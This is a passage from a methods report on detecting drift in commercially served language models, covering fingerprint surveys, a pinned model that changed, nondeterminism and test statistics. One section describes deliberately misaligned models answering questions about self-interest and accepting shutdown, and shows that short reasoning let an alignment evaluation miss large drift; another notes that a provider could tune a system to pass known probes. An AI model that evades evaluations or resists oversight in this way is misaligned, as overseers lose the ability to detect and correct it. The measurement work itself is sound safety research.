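where s is one and the same configuration. The context can be a period of time, a jurisdiction, a group of users or a combination of these. A name can therefore be stable for one account over an afternoon and unstable across two countries or two months.

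The standard comes from ordinary software. Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code, computes the name of each saved version from its contents, so a different version must have a different name. Git also has branches, which move to newer versions by design, and tags, which stay put only because people agree not to move them. A model alias resembles a branch, while a pinned identifier is closer to a tag because it depends on the provider keeping a promise not to change the model behind it.

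They call a safety claim "bound" if the name leads later readers back to the configuration that somebody evaluated, and "unbound" if it doesn't.

The definition requires the same configuration every time, but Ristea and Mavroudis describe a failure as a name that leads to "materially different" configurations. Read strictly, the definition means that even a new batch of servers breaks stability. If only material differences count, someone has to decide which differences those are. For a closed model, the only evidence is usually its behavior, but the stable name was supposed to help interpret that behavior.

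### What OpenAI's fingerprints show

OpenAI has offered a more specific identifier than the model name, a field called system_fingerprint that contains a short string and is attached to each reply. The string identifies the backend configuration that served the request, and OpenAI advised developers to treat a change in it as a sign that the system had changed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the field could serve as a stable reference. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six model names. For each measurement, they sent 100 identical requests to one model name, at a temperature of 0 and with a fixed seed (a number meant to make random draws repeatable). They sent all requests from one American account and one network address, so differences in the fingerprint had to come from OpenAI's side.

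| Model name | Type | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | pinned | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | pinned | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | pinned | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | pinned | 77 | 14.8% |

The last column limits how often two requests could have the same fingerprint. If fingerprint k has share pₖ, two requests drawn at random from the survey match with probability Σ pₖ², which can't exceed the largest share because the shares add up to 1. So even under the steadiest model name, at least 81% of random pairs had different fingerprints, and under gpt-4.1 at least 92% did. An evaluator who followed OpenAI's advice would have flagged a change almost every time.

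These counts don't show how often the configurations changed. Dividing them by the survey's 61 days gives 0.6 to 3.7 distinct fingerprints per day, but many configurations may have been running at the same time while others replaced each other. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the fingerprints both rotate and drift, but their published totals pool the two months, so readers can't tell how much of each occurred.

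The counts also don't show that anyone received different answers. Ristea and Mavroudis tabulate the fingerprints without comparing the replies that came with them, and OpenAI has never published exactly what the string encodes. If groups of servers with the same weights have different fingerprints, 223 fingerprints may reflect very little variation in behavior. The survey establishes that a pinned name leads to many serving configurations, but not whether the weights behind the name changed.

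The field still had some use. A single fingerprint is nearly useless as an identifier, but the set collected over hundreds of requests can show which snapshot an alias points to. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot, 94% of all those seen under the snapshot's name, which fits OpenAI's documentation of where the alias pointed. The May and November snapshots shared none with any other name. However, OpenAI has marked the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API doesn't return it.

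Ristea and Mavroudis propose two replacements. In cryptographic attestation, the provider runs the model inside protected hardware that signs each reply with a key tied to the exact weights and software. Any change in configuration would then produce a different attestation report. This requires the provider's cooperation and equipment that doesn't yet exist at commercial scale. In behavioral fingerprinting, an outsider can work without the provider's cooperation by recording how the model answers a set of probe questions and later checking whether it still answers that way. Detecting changes from token probabilities is a variant of this method. LLMmap, an existing tool, distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using eight questions, but detecting a small change within one version is harder, and a provider that recognized the probes could tune the new system to pass them. Ristea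 and Mavroudis therefore suggest publishing some probes so that others can repeat the check, and keeping a rotating set private.

### A pinned model that behaved differently after seven weeks

Huang asked ten models yes-or-no questions about moral dilemmas while varying features that shouldn't affect the answer, such as which option came first, or whether the question asked if the model approved of or opposed an action. Huang also compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June 2026 with the same model in August. The requests used the pinned name claude-sonnet-4-6 and went through the same channel, whose fixed text had not changed.

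| Measure, on matched questions | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the order of the options, reasoning off | −0.176 | −0.091 |
| Effect of switching "approve" and "oppose", reasoning off | −0.273 | −0.273 |
| Length of reasoning at low effort | 279 characters | 0 characters |
| Share of replies with any reasoning at low effort | 59% | 0% |

The two effects are on a scale from −1 to +1, where zero means the feature made no difference. The model also began refusing to answer two dilemmas about veterinary care that it had answered before.

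The loss of reasoning is the best supported of these results. If the model still reasoned before 59% of its replies, even twenty independent replies in a row without reasoning would occur about once in 50 million tries. Anyone who compared low-effort answers from the two months would have been comparing a model that often reasoned with one that never did, and reasoning alone can change the answers. Huang could get the reasoning back only by requesting maximum effort. The model then reasoned before every reply, at about 80% of June's volume, so the change did not restore the June configuration.

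The evidence for the order effect is weaker. The comparison used 768 trials, and the reduction in magnitude from −0.176 to −0.091 is based on 11 matched groups of questions. Two larger comparisons also found reductions, of 41% and 48%, so the direction is fairly credible, but Huang does not consider the estimate of the size precise.

Huang takes the unchanged −0.273 as a sign that drift is selective, so that a single summary score could hide it. But the paper's algebra also allows for two changes that cancelled out. The steady measure appears to be the one taken with "yes" printed first, which Huang shows is the sum of a pull toward a position on the page and a pull toward a word. If the position pull halved while the sum stayed the same, the word pull must have grown by the same amount. The order effect in the table is related to the position pull but not identical to it, so these data can't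 distinguish stability from cancellation. The exact match to three decimals is also partly luck, since the model was answering at a temperature of 1.

Huang used 920 prompts that the study had sent twice, identical to the byte, as a baseline for "no drift". Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.8% after two weeks, and GPT-5.6 Luna only 85.6% after three to fourteen days. The changed answers mostly cancelled out, so the models' average positions on the dilemmas moved by at most 0.007 for the two Claude models and by 0.001 for Luna. But a bias measure for one dilemma moved by 0.17 on Luna, even though the wording was identical both times.

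None of these rates is for Sonnet 4.6, and they differ so much between models that using another model's rate is risky. An average position is also steadier than an order effect estimated from 11 groups. The systems could have changed during the days or weeks between the two rounds, so the rates combine chance with any drift.

Huang does not claim to know what changed. Reasoning was off, so the amount of reasoning can't explain the order effect, and both measurements used the same channel. That leaves a change in the serving layer, or in the weights if Anthropic broke its promise to keep them fixed. Huang measured on two dates seven weeks apart, so can't tell when the change happened or whether it came all at once. Huang found no notice from Anthropic about the change.

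### What a command-line client adds

Huang could rule out the channel only after intercepting what the client programs sent. The Claude client sent its default system prompt, its tool declarations and about 5,500 characters describing the computer it was running on. OpenAI's Codex client added a 21,335-character system prompt, a 6,718-character developer message and 8 tools. Google's Gemini client sent a general instruction to be helpful, 15 tool declarations and an extra turn describing the session.

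Settings can reduce this text but not remove it. At its minimum, the Claude client still added two lines identifying itself and a reminder of about 370 characters, 115 tokens in total. Codex added a one-line instruction and descriptions of four tools, about 1,072 tokens. Clients may also make their own model calls. Huang found one that sent the whole test question to a second model to get a title for the session.

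Some of the added text changes automatically. The Claude client's minimal text stayed the same across four periods of client versions, except for the date and version number stamped on each request. A later release changed how the client numbered messages. The date and version number are part of the model's input, so a request sent in August always differs slightly from one sent in June.

How much this matters depends on the model. For Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning off, the rate of readable answers differed by only 0.1 percentage points between runs through the client and runs without it. For Haiku 4.5 with a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, the difference was 29 points. These comparisons also mix channel with time, and Huang could partly separate the two only for Sonnet 4.6, the one model with June and August runs through the same channel. Sonnet 4.6's order effect was 0.057 smaller in the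 later direct runs than in the client runs. Huang attributes a fall of 0.091 to time, which leaves a rise of 0.034 that chance could explain. The 0.091 looks like a slip, because it is the value the effect reached in August, and the fall from June was 0.085. Using 0.085 leaves a rise of 0.028 and does not change the conclusion that time accounts for most of a difference that would otherwise have looked like an effect of the client.

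### What the providers promise

Anthropic promises to keep a pinned model fixed, but the promise doesn't cover the serving layer, where the company expects only "minor differences". The undated name claude-sonnet-4-6 carries the strongest guarantee available. Some users assume that a dated name would pin the model more securely, but Huang found that Anthropic's API has no dated name for it.

Huang argues that a fall from 59% to zero in how often the model reasons is more than a minor difference. Outsiders can't tell whether it breaks Anthropic's promise, because they can't find out whether the rule for when to reason belongs to the configuration or to the sampling logic. If it belongs to the configuration, Anthropic changed something it had promised to keep fixed. If it belongs to the sampling logic, Anthropic stayed within its exemption and only understated what the exemption allows.

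Ristea and Mavroudis report that OpenAI documents its dated snapshots as immutable versions. Their fingerprint counts show that the system running behind a dated name can change, contrary to common belief, even if the model itself does not. OpenAI is phasing out system_fingerprint, so users of its newer interface also lose the one signal in each reply that might have pointed to such a change.

A pinned name is still worth using, because it removes the largest and most likely source of change, a new model behind an alias.

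### Recording the system and the channel

Since the provider won't document the serving layer day by day, the evaluator has to keep a record detailed enough to rule out other causes of a difference between two waves. In the equation for that difference, identical requests set Δq and Δc to zero. Archived replies let the evaluator rescore both waves with one parser and one judge, which removes Δp and Δj. Any remaining difference comes from the serving layer, the weights or chance.

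1. Call the provider's API directly, with a pinned identifier and no client program in between. Where a client is unavoidable, Huang recommends a small local program that rewrites each outgoing request into the plain documented form, together with a capture of what actually leaves the machine. The next best choice is a client with its additions switched off as far as possible and regular checks of what it still sends. Huang advises against ever using a coding agent in its default configuration.

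2. Set every parameter explicitly, even where the default is the desired value. Anthropic changed Claude Code's default effort twice in five weeks, and a request that stated the effort would not have moved with it. Then log what the model actually did, because a requested effort is not a delivered one. In Huang's main data, Sonnet 4.6 at low effort used no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of calls, and with a manual budget of 8,000 tokens it used a median of seven.

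3. Archive each raw request and the complete raw reply, including the model name the reply reports, any fingerprint and the token counts. The number of input tokens is a cheap check for hidden text. Huang found that switching on a manual reasoning budget added exactly 29 input tokens to thousands of otherwise identical prompts, though the only difference in the request was the budget setting. If the count for an unchanged prompt shifts between waves, something on the provider's side is adding or removing text, or counting it differently.

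4. Log the time of each request, the region it came from, the account and the platform, and keep all but the time constant. Providers test new versions on some users first and may serve different configurations in different countries. In the worst hour of August 2025, a Sonnet 4 request through Anthropic's own service was about 90 times as likely to go astray as one through Bedrock at its peak.

5. Hash any text the client adds. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a string of 64 characters, and changing a single letter gives a different string. Replace the date and version stamps with a fixed placeholder first, or every request will have its own hash. Store the original as well, because two different hashes show that the text changed but not how.

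6. Mix the questions in time. Huang worked through one form of question after another, and 13 of the 23 configurations took a week or more, so in those data a change in the system can't be separated from a change in the questions. Sending every form in random order throughout the wave avoids this. Before adding new data to old, Huang also recommends re-running part of the old set and reporting how far the answers moved.

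7. Read the provider's incident log and engineering posts when the wave ends, and again a month or two later. Anthropic first described the routing bug in its log five weeks after it began, and anyone who had tested Sonnet 4 in early August needed their own timestamps to work out whether it could have touched their data.

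## Measuring how much an unchanged model varies

Even when the evaluator has a complete record of the system and the channel, two waves can differ by chance. The most direct way to measure this variation is a null test, in which the evaluator runs the same evaluation twice on the same system, close together in time, and compares the runs as if they came from different months. The true difference is zero, so any difference the evaluator finds is noise. The null test should come first, because without it the evaluator can't tell whether a fall of three points is unusual.

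### Running a null test

The evaluator first fixes everything the real comparison will use: the questions, settings, number of replies per question, parser, judge, and rule for discarding failed requests. The harness then sends the whole set twice, preferably alternating between the two runs so that a mid-test change on the provider's side affects both equally. Every request has to reach the model, because some harnesses save replies and reuse them when a prompt repeats, which would make the two runs agree perfectly and the noise look like zero.

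The evaluator compares the two runs with the same code that will later compare the waves, including any subgroups and secondary measures they plan to report. These can be much noisier than the average, as one of Huang's bias measures was for GPT-5.6 Luna.

One pair of runs gives only one difference, which may be small by luck, so the evaluator should run several. If k pairs differ by d₁, d₂ and so on up to dₖ, the noise level is

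s = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₖ²) / k)

The formula doesn't subtract the average difference, because the true difference is zero. Suppose five pairs differ by 1.2, −2.4, 0.6, −1.8 and 2.0 points. Then s is about 1.7 points. Five pairs give only a rough estimate of s, so the usual multiplier for 95% confidence rises from 1.96 to 2.57. A difference between two real waves would therefore have to exceed about 4.4 points to be distinguishable from this variation.

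Null tests can also check any confidence intervals the analysis produces. About one in twenty 95% intervals should exclude zero. If many more do, the intervals are too narrow, perhaps because the analysis counts reworded versions of one question as independent evidence.

A noise level measured on one test doesn't carry over to another. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, reanalyzed studies that repeatedly asked models to recommend brands. With five runs per prompt, reliability on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.96 across 250 different questions, so the averages distinguished the questions very well. Across five wordings of a single question, it was 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.52. The first version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs, but these turned out to be based on synthetic data. Żatuchin, whose company sells a product that uses the method, withdrew them and now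 uses a pilot to determine the number of runs.

The time between the two runs determines which kinds of noise the test can pick up. Runs in the same hour may reach the same servers under similar load, so they give a lower limit on the noise between waves months apart. Runs a week apart include more of the provider's ordinary variation, but the system may really have changed in that week. Evaluators can do both, and if differences grow with the gap, something besides random sampling is contributing to them.

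### Why identical prompts get different replies

When the temperature is above 0, most of the variation usually comes from random token sampling. How much this affects a score depends on the model's chance of answering each question correctly. If that chance is p, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. Two models can therefore both average 80% on 500 questions but vary by different amounts. If one has an 80% chance on every question, its score has a standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs. If the other always gets the same 350 right and the same 50 wrong, and has a 50% chance on each of the remaining 100, its standard deviation is 1.0 point.

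Replies also vary at a temperature of 0, where the model should always pick the most probable token. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated prompts 20 or 30 times at this setting and divided the number of distinct replies by the number of runs. The result was 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini, which OpenAI serves through its API, and 0.09 for a small Llama model on a local GPU. These figures slightly overstate the variation, since even 30 identical replies would give 1/30, or 0.03. They also count any change of wording, so they don't show that scores vary.

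Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, showed that a common explanation for this variation, that a GPU's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models. A GPU that repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times got exactly the same result each time. The explanation is right that order can affect the result. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition (with three digits, 1230 + 23.4 becomes 1250), so adding a long list of numbers in a different order can give a different total.

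To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in batches of varying size. The number of requests in a batch affects how the software splits up its sums, so the same prompt can produce slightly different numbers when the server is busy and when it is quiet. This rarely matters unless two tokens are almost equally probable. Then a rounding difference can change which one comes first, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that choice.

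Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. It got 80 distinct replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A test of where Feynman was born might well have accepted both, so replies can differ widely in wording without changing the score.

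The lab fixed this by rewriting the three operations that add up long lists of numbers (normalization, matrix multiplication and attention) so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size. All 1,000 replies were then identical, but generating them was slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds without the fix, 55 with it, and 42 after the lab improved the attention code. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the open-source server SGLang now offers deterministic inference that builds on this work.

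Evaluators can't make a closed model's servers deterministic, but they can run an open model on their own deterministic server as a control. If the model and server stay unchanged, the replies should be the same in every wave, and any change in the model's score must come from the harness or the judge.

Hardware has a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of GPUs, or the batch size, can significantly alter replies even when the model always picks the top token. Reasoning models are the most sensitive because an early rounding difference can redirect a long chain of reasoning and change the final answer. A provider that moves a model to new chips may therefore shift its scores without changing the weights. Routing determines which hardware handles each request, so two runs on the same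 afternoon may agree more closely than two runs on different days.

### Memory, time limits and other noise in agent tests

Tests of agents are noisier because the model takes many steps, and each one can go differently. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by three models at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at a temperature of 0. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, at least 2.1 points, so an unchanged agent could appear to gain or lose 4 points.

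An agent also needs a computer to work on, usually a container, which is an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processing power. Anthropic measured the effect of that share in *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026). Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Its system treated each task's recommended memory as a hard limit and killed any container that exceeded it, even briefly. The official leaderboard ran on a more lenient system.

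Anthropic then ran the same model and tasks under six resource settings. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks at the strict limit to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. Success rates rose by 6 points between the strict limit and no limit. The increase up to three times the recommended resources was within the noise, because most tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, so the extra memory must have done more than prevent crashes. It also let agents use methods that were impossible under tighter limits. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of standard Python packages, which crashed the container unless it had generous memory.

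On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, giving them five times the baseline memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being skeptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups match.

A back-to-back null test won't detect this problem, because both runs have the same memory limit. It can arise when an evaluator changes cloud hosts between waves, or when the host changes how it enforces limits. For every wave, agent evaluators should record the guaranteed memory, the memory limit at which the container is killed, and the time limit. They should also count infrastructure errors separately from wrong answers.

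The tests also need repairs. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which changed 28 tasks. Pass rates rose most on tasks that agents had been failing because of drift in the task environment, mismatched resources or faulty specifications. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to recalibrate memory and processing power and gave every task an eight-hour limit. Leading models now rarely run out of time, although Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes does.

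Terminal-Bench also adopted a version numbering system that shows evaluators which old results they can reuse. If the first number changes, old attempts are no longer comparable and evaluators must run the models again. If the second changes, they can keep the attempts but must grade them again. If the third changes, old scores remain valid.

Infrastructure failures can also remove tasks from a test. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. The missing 23 are 4.6% of the test, more than many reported differences between models. If two waves lose different tasks, the evaluator should compare them on the tasks that ran in both and report how many dropped out. This only partly fixes the problem, because a model that has started using more memory will lose more of its hardest tasks.

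### Do models get worse at busy times?

The most detailed evidence that a model's performance varies in regular cycles comes from Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*. They asked a pinned snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025, and collected 6,930 answers. The average score was 0.632 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no trend over the three months. They used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into regular cycles of different lengths. Six cycles, from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days, passed their significance test and together accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the ten-answer averages. They suggest that providers may be using less resource-intensive computation when their servers are busy.

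Chance explains the results about as well. The analysis tested 87 frequencies, each with a 5% probability of a false positive, so pure noise would produce four or five "significant" cycles on average. If the tests were independent, it would produce six or more over a quarter of the time. None of the six cycles found has a period of 24 hours, the obvious length if demand drives the rhythm. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest this is because the daily pattern differs across the week, which should produce cycles of 21.0 and 28.0 hours, but they found cycles of 21.0 and 30.9 hours.

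The size of the variation is a stronger objection. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.260. If the model's true average never changed, the mean of ten answers would have a variance of 0.260² / 10, or 0.0068. The paper doesn't report the observed variance, but it works out to about 0.0069 from the published figures. Random sampling therefore explains almost all of the variation, so a rhythm is unlikely to explain a fifth of it. Allowing for uncertainty in the estimate, a real rhythm might explain an eighth at most. A better test would be to find the cycles in the first half of the data and see whether they predict the second half.

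Other studies found little or no change in results with the time or day. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), the hour of the day explained less than 0.11% of the variance in whether answers to a question were correct, and the day of the week less than 0.04%. In *Agents of Discovery* (2025), GPT-4.1 repeated an agent task over five days. It replied faster at the weekend, but its average results stayed fairly stable.

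*GardenBench* (2026) charts the daily accuracy of many models from August 17 to 31, 2026. Every model's accuracy fluctuated slightly, with DeepSeek's two V4 models varying the most, and none showed a consistent trend. Daily averages alone can't show whether DeepSeek's models were changing or just noisier. The evaluator would need two runs on the same day to tell.

Schmalbach, a software developer, quotes Anthropic's 2025 statement that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The statement is compatible with the batch-size effect, in which load changes the rounding without anyone deciding to make answers worse.

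Time-of-day effects are most likely in agent tests, because slower replies leave less time to finish before a deadline. Anthropic noticed that pass rates in its agent tests fluctuated with the time of day and suspected changes in API speed, but didn't measure the effect formally. It recommends running such tests at several times and on several days. Repeating the same schedule in each wave requires no extra runs and keeps a daily or weekly pattern from being mistaken for drift.

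### Testing the test with known changes

A null test shows how much a measurement moves when nothing has changed, but not whether it would move if something had. Kaplan tested both, using two open models that could be altered by known amounts: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't.

Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest, which asked whether the model would decline resources or autonomy its task didn't need, and 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. A separate model rewrote each question in six ways, for 180 prompts per topic. A third set had 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. Another language model labelled the replies, and the tested model's score was the share that counted as aligned. Because answers to six versions of one question tend to agree, Kaplan calculated the confidence intervals from these groups of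 six instead of single prompts.

Each of 40 model configurations answered every question twice. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, matching the 5% expected by chance. The interval excluded zero in one case on oversight and in none on harmful requests. These results are reassuring, but 40 cases are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, since 2 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 17%.

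Kaplan also had the same scorer label 600 replies a second time, and 98.5% of the labels stayed the same. In comparisons on self-interest, the scorer accounted for 2 to 16% of the noise and the models' randomness for 73 to 96%. Asking more questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better scorer. The scorer's share reflects only its inconsistency, not errors it makes every time, though such errors may cancel when the same scorer grades both waves.

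Moving the unmodified Qwen model to another server instance shifted its score by up to about 3 points. In one comparison, the score fell by 2.8 points, with an interval that excluded zero. When Kaplan set aside replies that had misunderstood the question, the fall shrank to 0.3 points, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from the server and how much from how the scorer handled those replies.

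The smallest change the test could detect, with an 80% chance of success, varied widely between configurations:

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 3.2 points | 5.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 8.0 points | 8.7 points | 21.7 points |
| Llama | 10.8 points | 11.3 points | 19.6 points |

On self-interest, the results were most precise for Qwen with reasoning on, because it gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, which leaves little room for random variation. The same design gave much less precise results for Llama, which gave the aligned answer about 63% of the time.

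The known amounts of drift came from Kaplan's training on medical advice, which varied the share of harmful answers but always used 6,000 questions. The table shows how many points each copy's self-interest score moved relative to a copy trained only on correct advice. A negative number means the copy was less aligned.

| Share of harmful answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
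| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

At 75% harmful data, the Qwen copy's score moved by 30.4 points with reasoning off but only 1.2 with reasoning on, well within the noise. The version with reasoning on therefore missed a large change in the model, although it looked like the better instrument by the null test alone because it could detect changes less than half as large as the other version could.

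A little reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate experiment with the same 75% copy, the drift was 20.9 points with no reasoning and 4.7 points after at most 256 tokens of reasoning. Misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer appeared in fewer than 2% of replies, so the model wasn't planning something harmful and then hiding it. One possible explanation is that the harmful training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Another is that reasoning allows the original safety training to influence the answer again. Even 256 tokens of repeated dots seemed to hide some of the drift, though that result is less certain.

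Both headline numbers are uncertain. The 1.2-point result compares models on different server instances. Taken alone, it rules out a change of more than about 3 points, but the servers could add another 3, so a drift of almost 6 points might have gone unnoticed. Kaplan also discarded replies that ran out of tokens before answering and asked again, which appears to have hidden some drift. When a later experiment on one server cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the 75% copy moved by 4.4 points. The 30.4 is uncertain because two later runs without reasoning gave 20.9 and 22.9. The difference between the two settings is still far too large to be noise.

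Counting the discarded, unfinished replies would have revealed a change in the model that the self-interest score did not show. The original Qwen model almost never ran out of tokens, while the copy trained only on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of prompts, even though its self-interest score had hardly changed.

Kaplan studied two small open models in a chat format and trained them to produce the drift. Provider updates to a large closed model may change behavior in other ways, and reasoning may hide more or less of the change than it did in Kaplan's models. The noise figures also don't apply to closed models, because Kaplan could run most comparisons on a single server, while a closed model's requests may go to many. An evaluator of a closed model can still use the method by running a null test with each reasoning setting the provider offers, then making a known change, such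 as adding an instruction to the system prompt, and checking whether the score changes.

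## Sample size, paired comparison and repeated testing

A null test measures how noisy one particular design is. An evaluator has to calculate the noise to choose a design in advance, or to judge a claim by someone who never ran a null test. Suppose an evaluator asks a closed model the same 500 questions once in March and once in June to find out whether it has changed. The model gets 400 right in March (80%) and 380 in June (76%).

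### Two averages or 500 pairs

The standard error of a score is the standard deviation the score would have if the evaluator could repeat the whole test many times. For a share p of n independent questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 1.8 points for March and 1.9 for June. The squares of the two errors add up, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 500) = 0.026

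or 2.6 points. The fall of 4 points is about 1.5 standard errors (z = 1.5). By convention, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance in 5% of comparisons of an unchanged system. The 95% interval here runs from a fall of 9.1 points to a rise of 1.1, so the two averages don't establish that anything changed.

This calculation would be right if the June questions were a fresh set. Because they are the same questions, the evaluator can compare the waves question by question:

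| | Right in June | Wrong in June | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in March | 365 | 35 | 400 |
| Wrong in March | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Total | 380 | 120 | 500 |

Each question scores −1 if the model lost it, +1 if it gained it and 0 otherwise. The average is −20/500, the same fall of 4 points. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, 50/500 − 0.04² = 0.0984, and the standard error is √(0.0984/500) = 0.014, or 1.4 points. The fall is now 2.85 standard errors, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 6.7 points, so it is significant even though the same data looked inconclusive before.

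Pairing works because some questions are hard for the model in both waves, and their difficulty drops out of the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes this as

Var(paired) = Var(s₁) + Var(s₂) − 2 Cov(s₁, s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the scores on one question in the two waves. In the example the scores have a correlation of 0.71, which removes 71% of the variance.

With few changed questions, the exact McNemar test is safer than the normal approximation. This is the coin-toss calculation used earlier for GPT-4's medical exam scores. A split at least as uneven as 35 to 15 comes up in 0.7% of sets of 50 tosses. Small test sets generally need this kind of care. Based on simulations, Arawjo (2026) warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* against using the popular bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, and his software reports no statistics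 for fewer than 15.

Published claims often give only the two averages, which are not enough for a paired analysis, but a reader can estimate the missing variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the variance of the paired difference was usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's score. For 500 questions at 80%, that gives a standard error of 1.8 points, so a difference should be at least 3.5 points before a reader takes it seriously. This estimate is probably cautious, because two waves of one system should agree more closely than two different models do.

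### The smallest change a test can detect

A true fall of exactly 1.96 standard errors would reach significance only half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the observed fall as to enlarge it. To be significant 80% of the time, the true change has to lie further out. A normally distributed value stays above its mean minus 0.84 standard deviations 80% of the time, so the true change δ must satisfy δ − 0.84 SE = 1.96 SE, or

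δ = (1.96 + 0.84) SE = 2.8 SE

The minimum detectable change is 7.3 points for the unpaired comparison in the example and 3.9 points for the paired one. The paired test will detect a true fall of 4 points about 81% of the time, and the unpaired test will detect it about 33% of the time.

An insensitive test also exaggerates the changes it detects. In the unpaired comparison, an observed fall must exceed 5.1 points to be significant, so any significant fall overstates a true fall of 4 points.

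HumanEval, a common programming test, has only 164 questions. For a model scoring near 50%, Wang calculates that a difference must reach 11 percentage points to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Either pairing the questions or averaging many replies to each lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Miller rearranges the same formula to find how many questions are needed to detect a given change, and concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. His example gives 969 questions for detecting a 3-point difference, but it mistakenly uses a paired variance of 1/9. For two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, the paired variance is 1/12, which lowers the number to about 730. The example also assumes that replies have no randomness. With one random reply per question, and Miller's own assumptions about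 difficulty, the number rises to about 3,600.

### More questions or more repeats

An evaluator who can afford more requests can add questions or ask each question several times. With n questions and K replies to each in both waves, the variance of the average paired difference is

Var = (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / n

The σ² terms measure the randomness in the replies in each wave, averaged over questions. A question that the model gets right with probability p contributes p(1 − p) to that average. The term ω² measures how much the true change varies between questions. It is zero if every question's chance of success changed by the same amount, including if none changed.

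The null test supplies σ². Two runs of an unchanged system disagree on a question with probability 2p(1 − p), so the share of questions that flip between right and wrong is 2σ². Suppose 40 of the 500 questions flip in a null test. Then σ² is 0.04, and subtracting 0.08 from the total of 0.0984 leaves an ω² of 0.0184. The formula now predicts how other designs would do:

| Questions | Replies to each, per wave | Requests per wave | Standard error | Minimum detectable change |
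|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.4 points | 3.9 points |
| 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 0.9 points | 2.5 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.7 points | 2.0 points |
| 500 | 16 | 8,000 | 0.7 points | 1.9 points |
| 8,000 | 1 | 8,000 | 0.4 points | 1.0 point |

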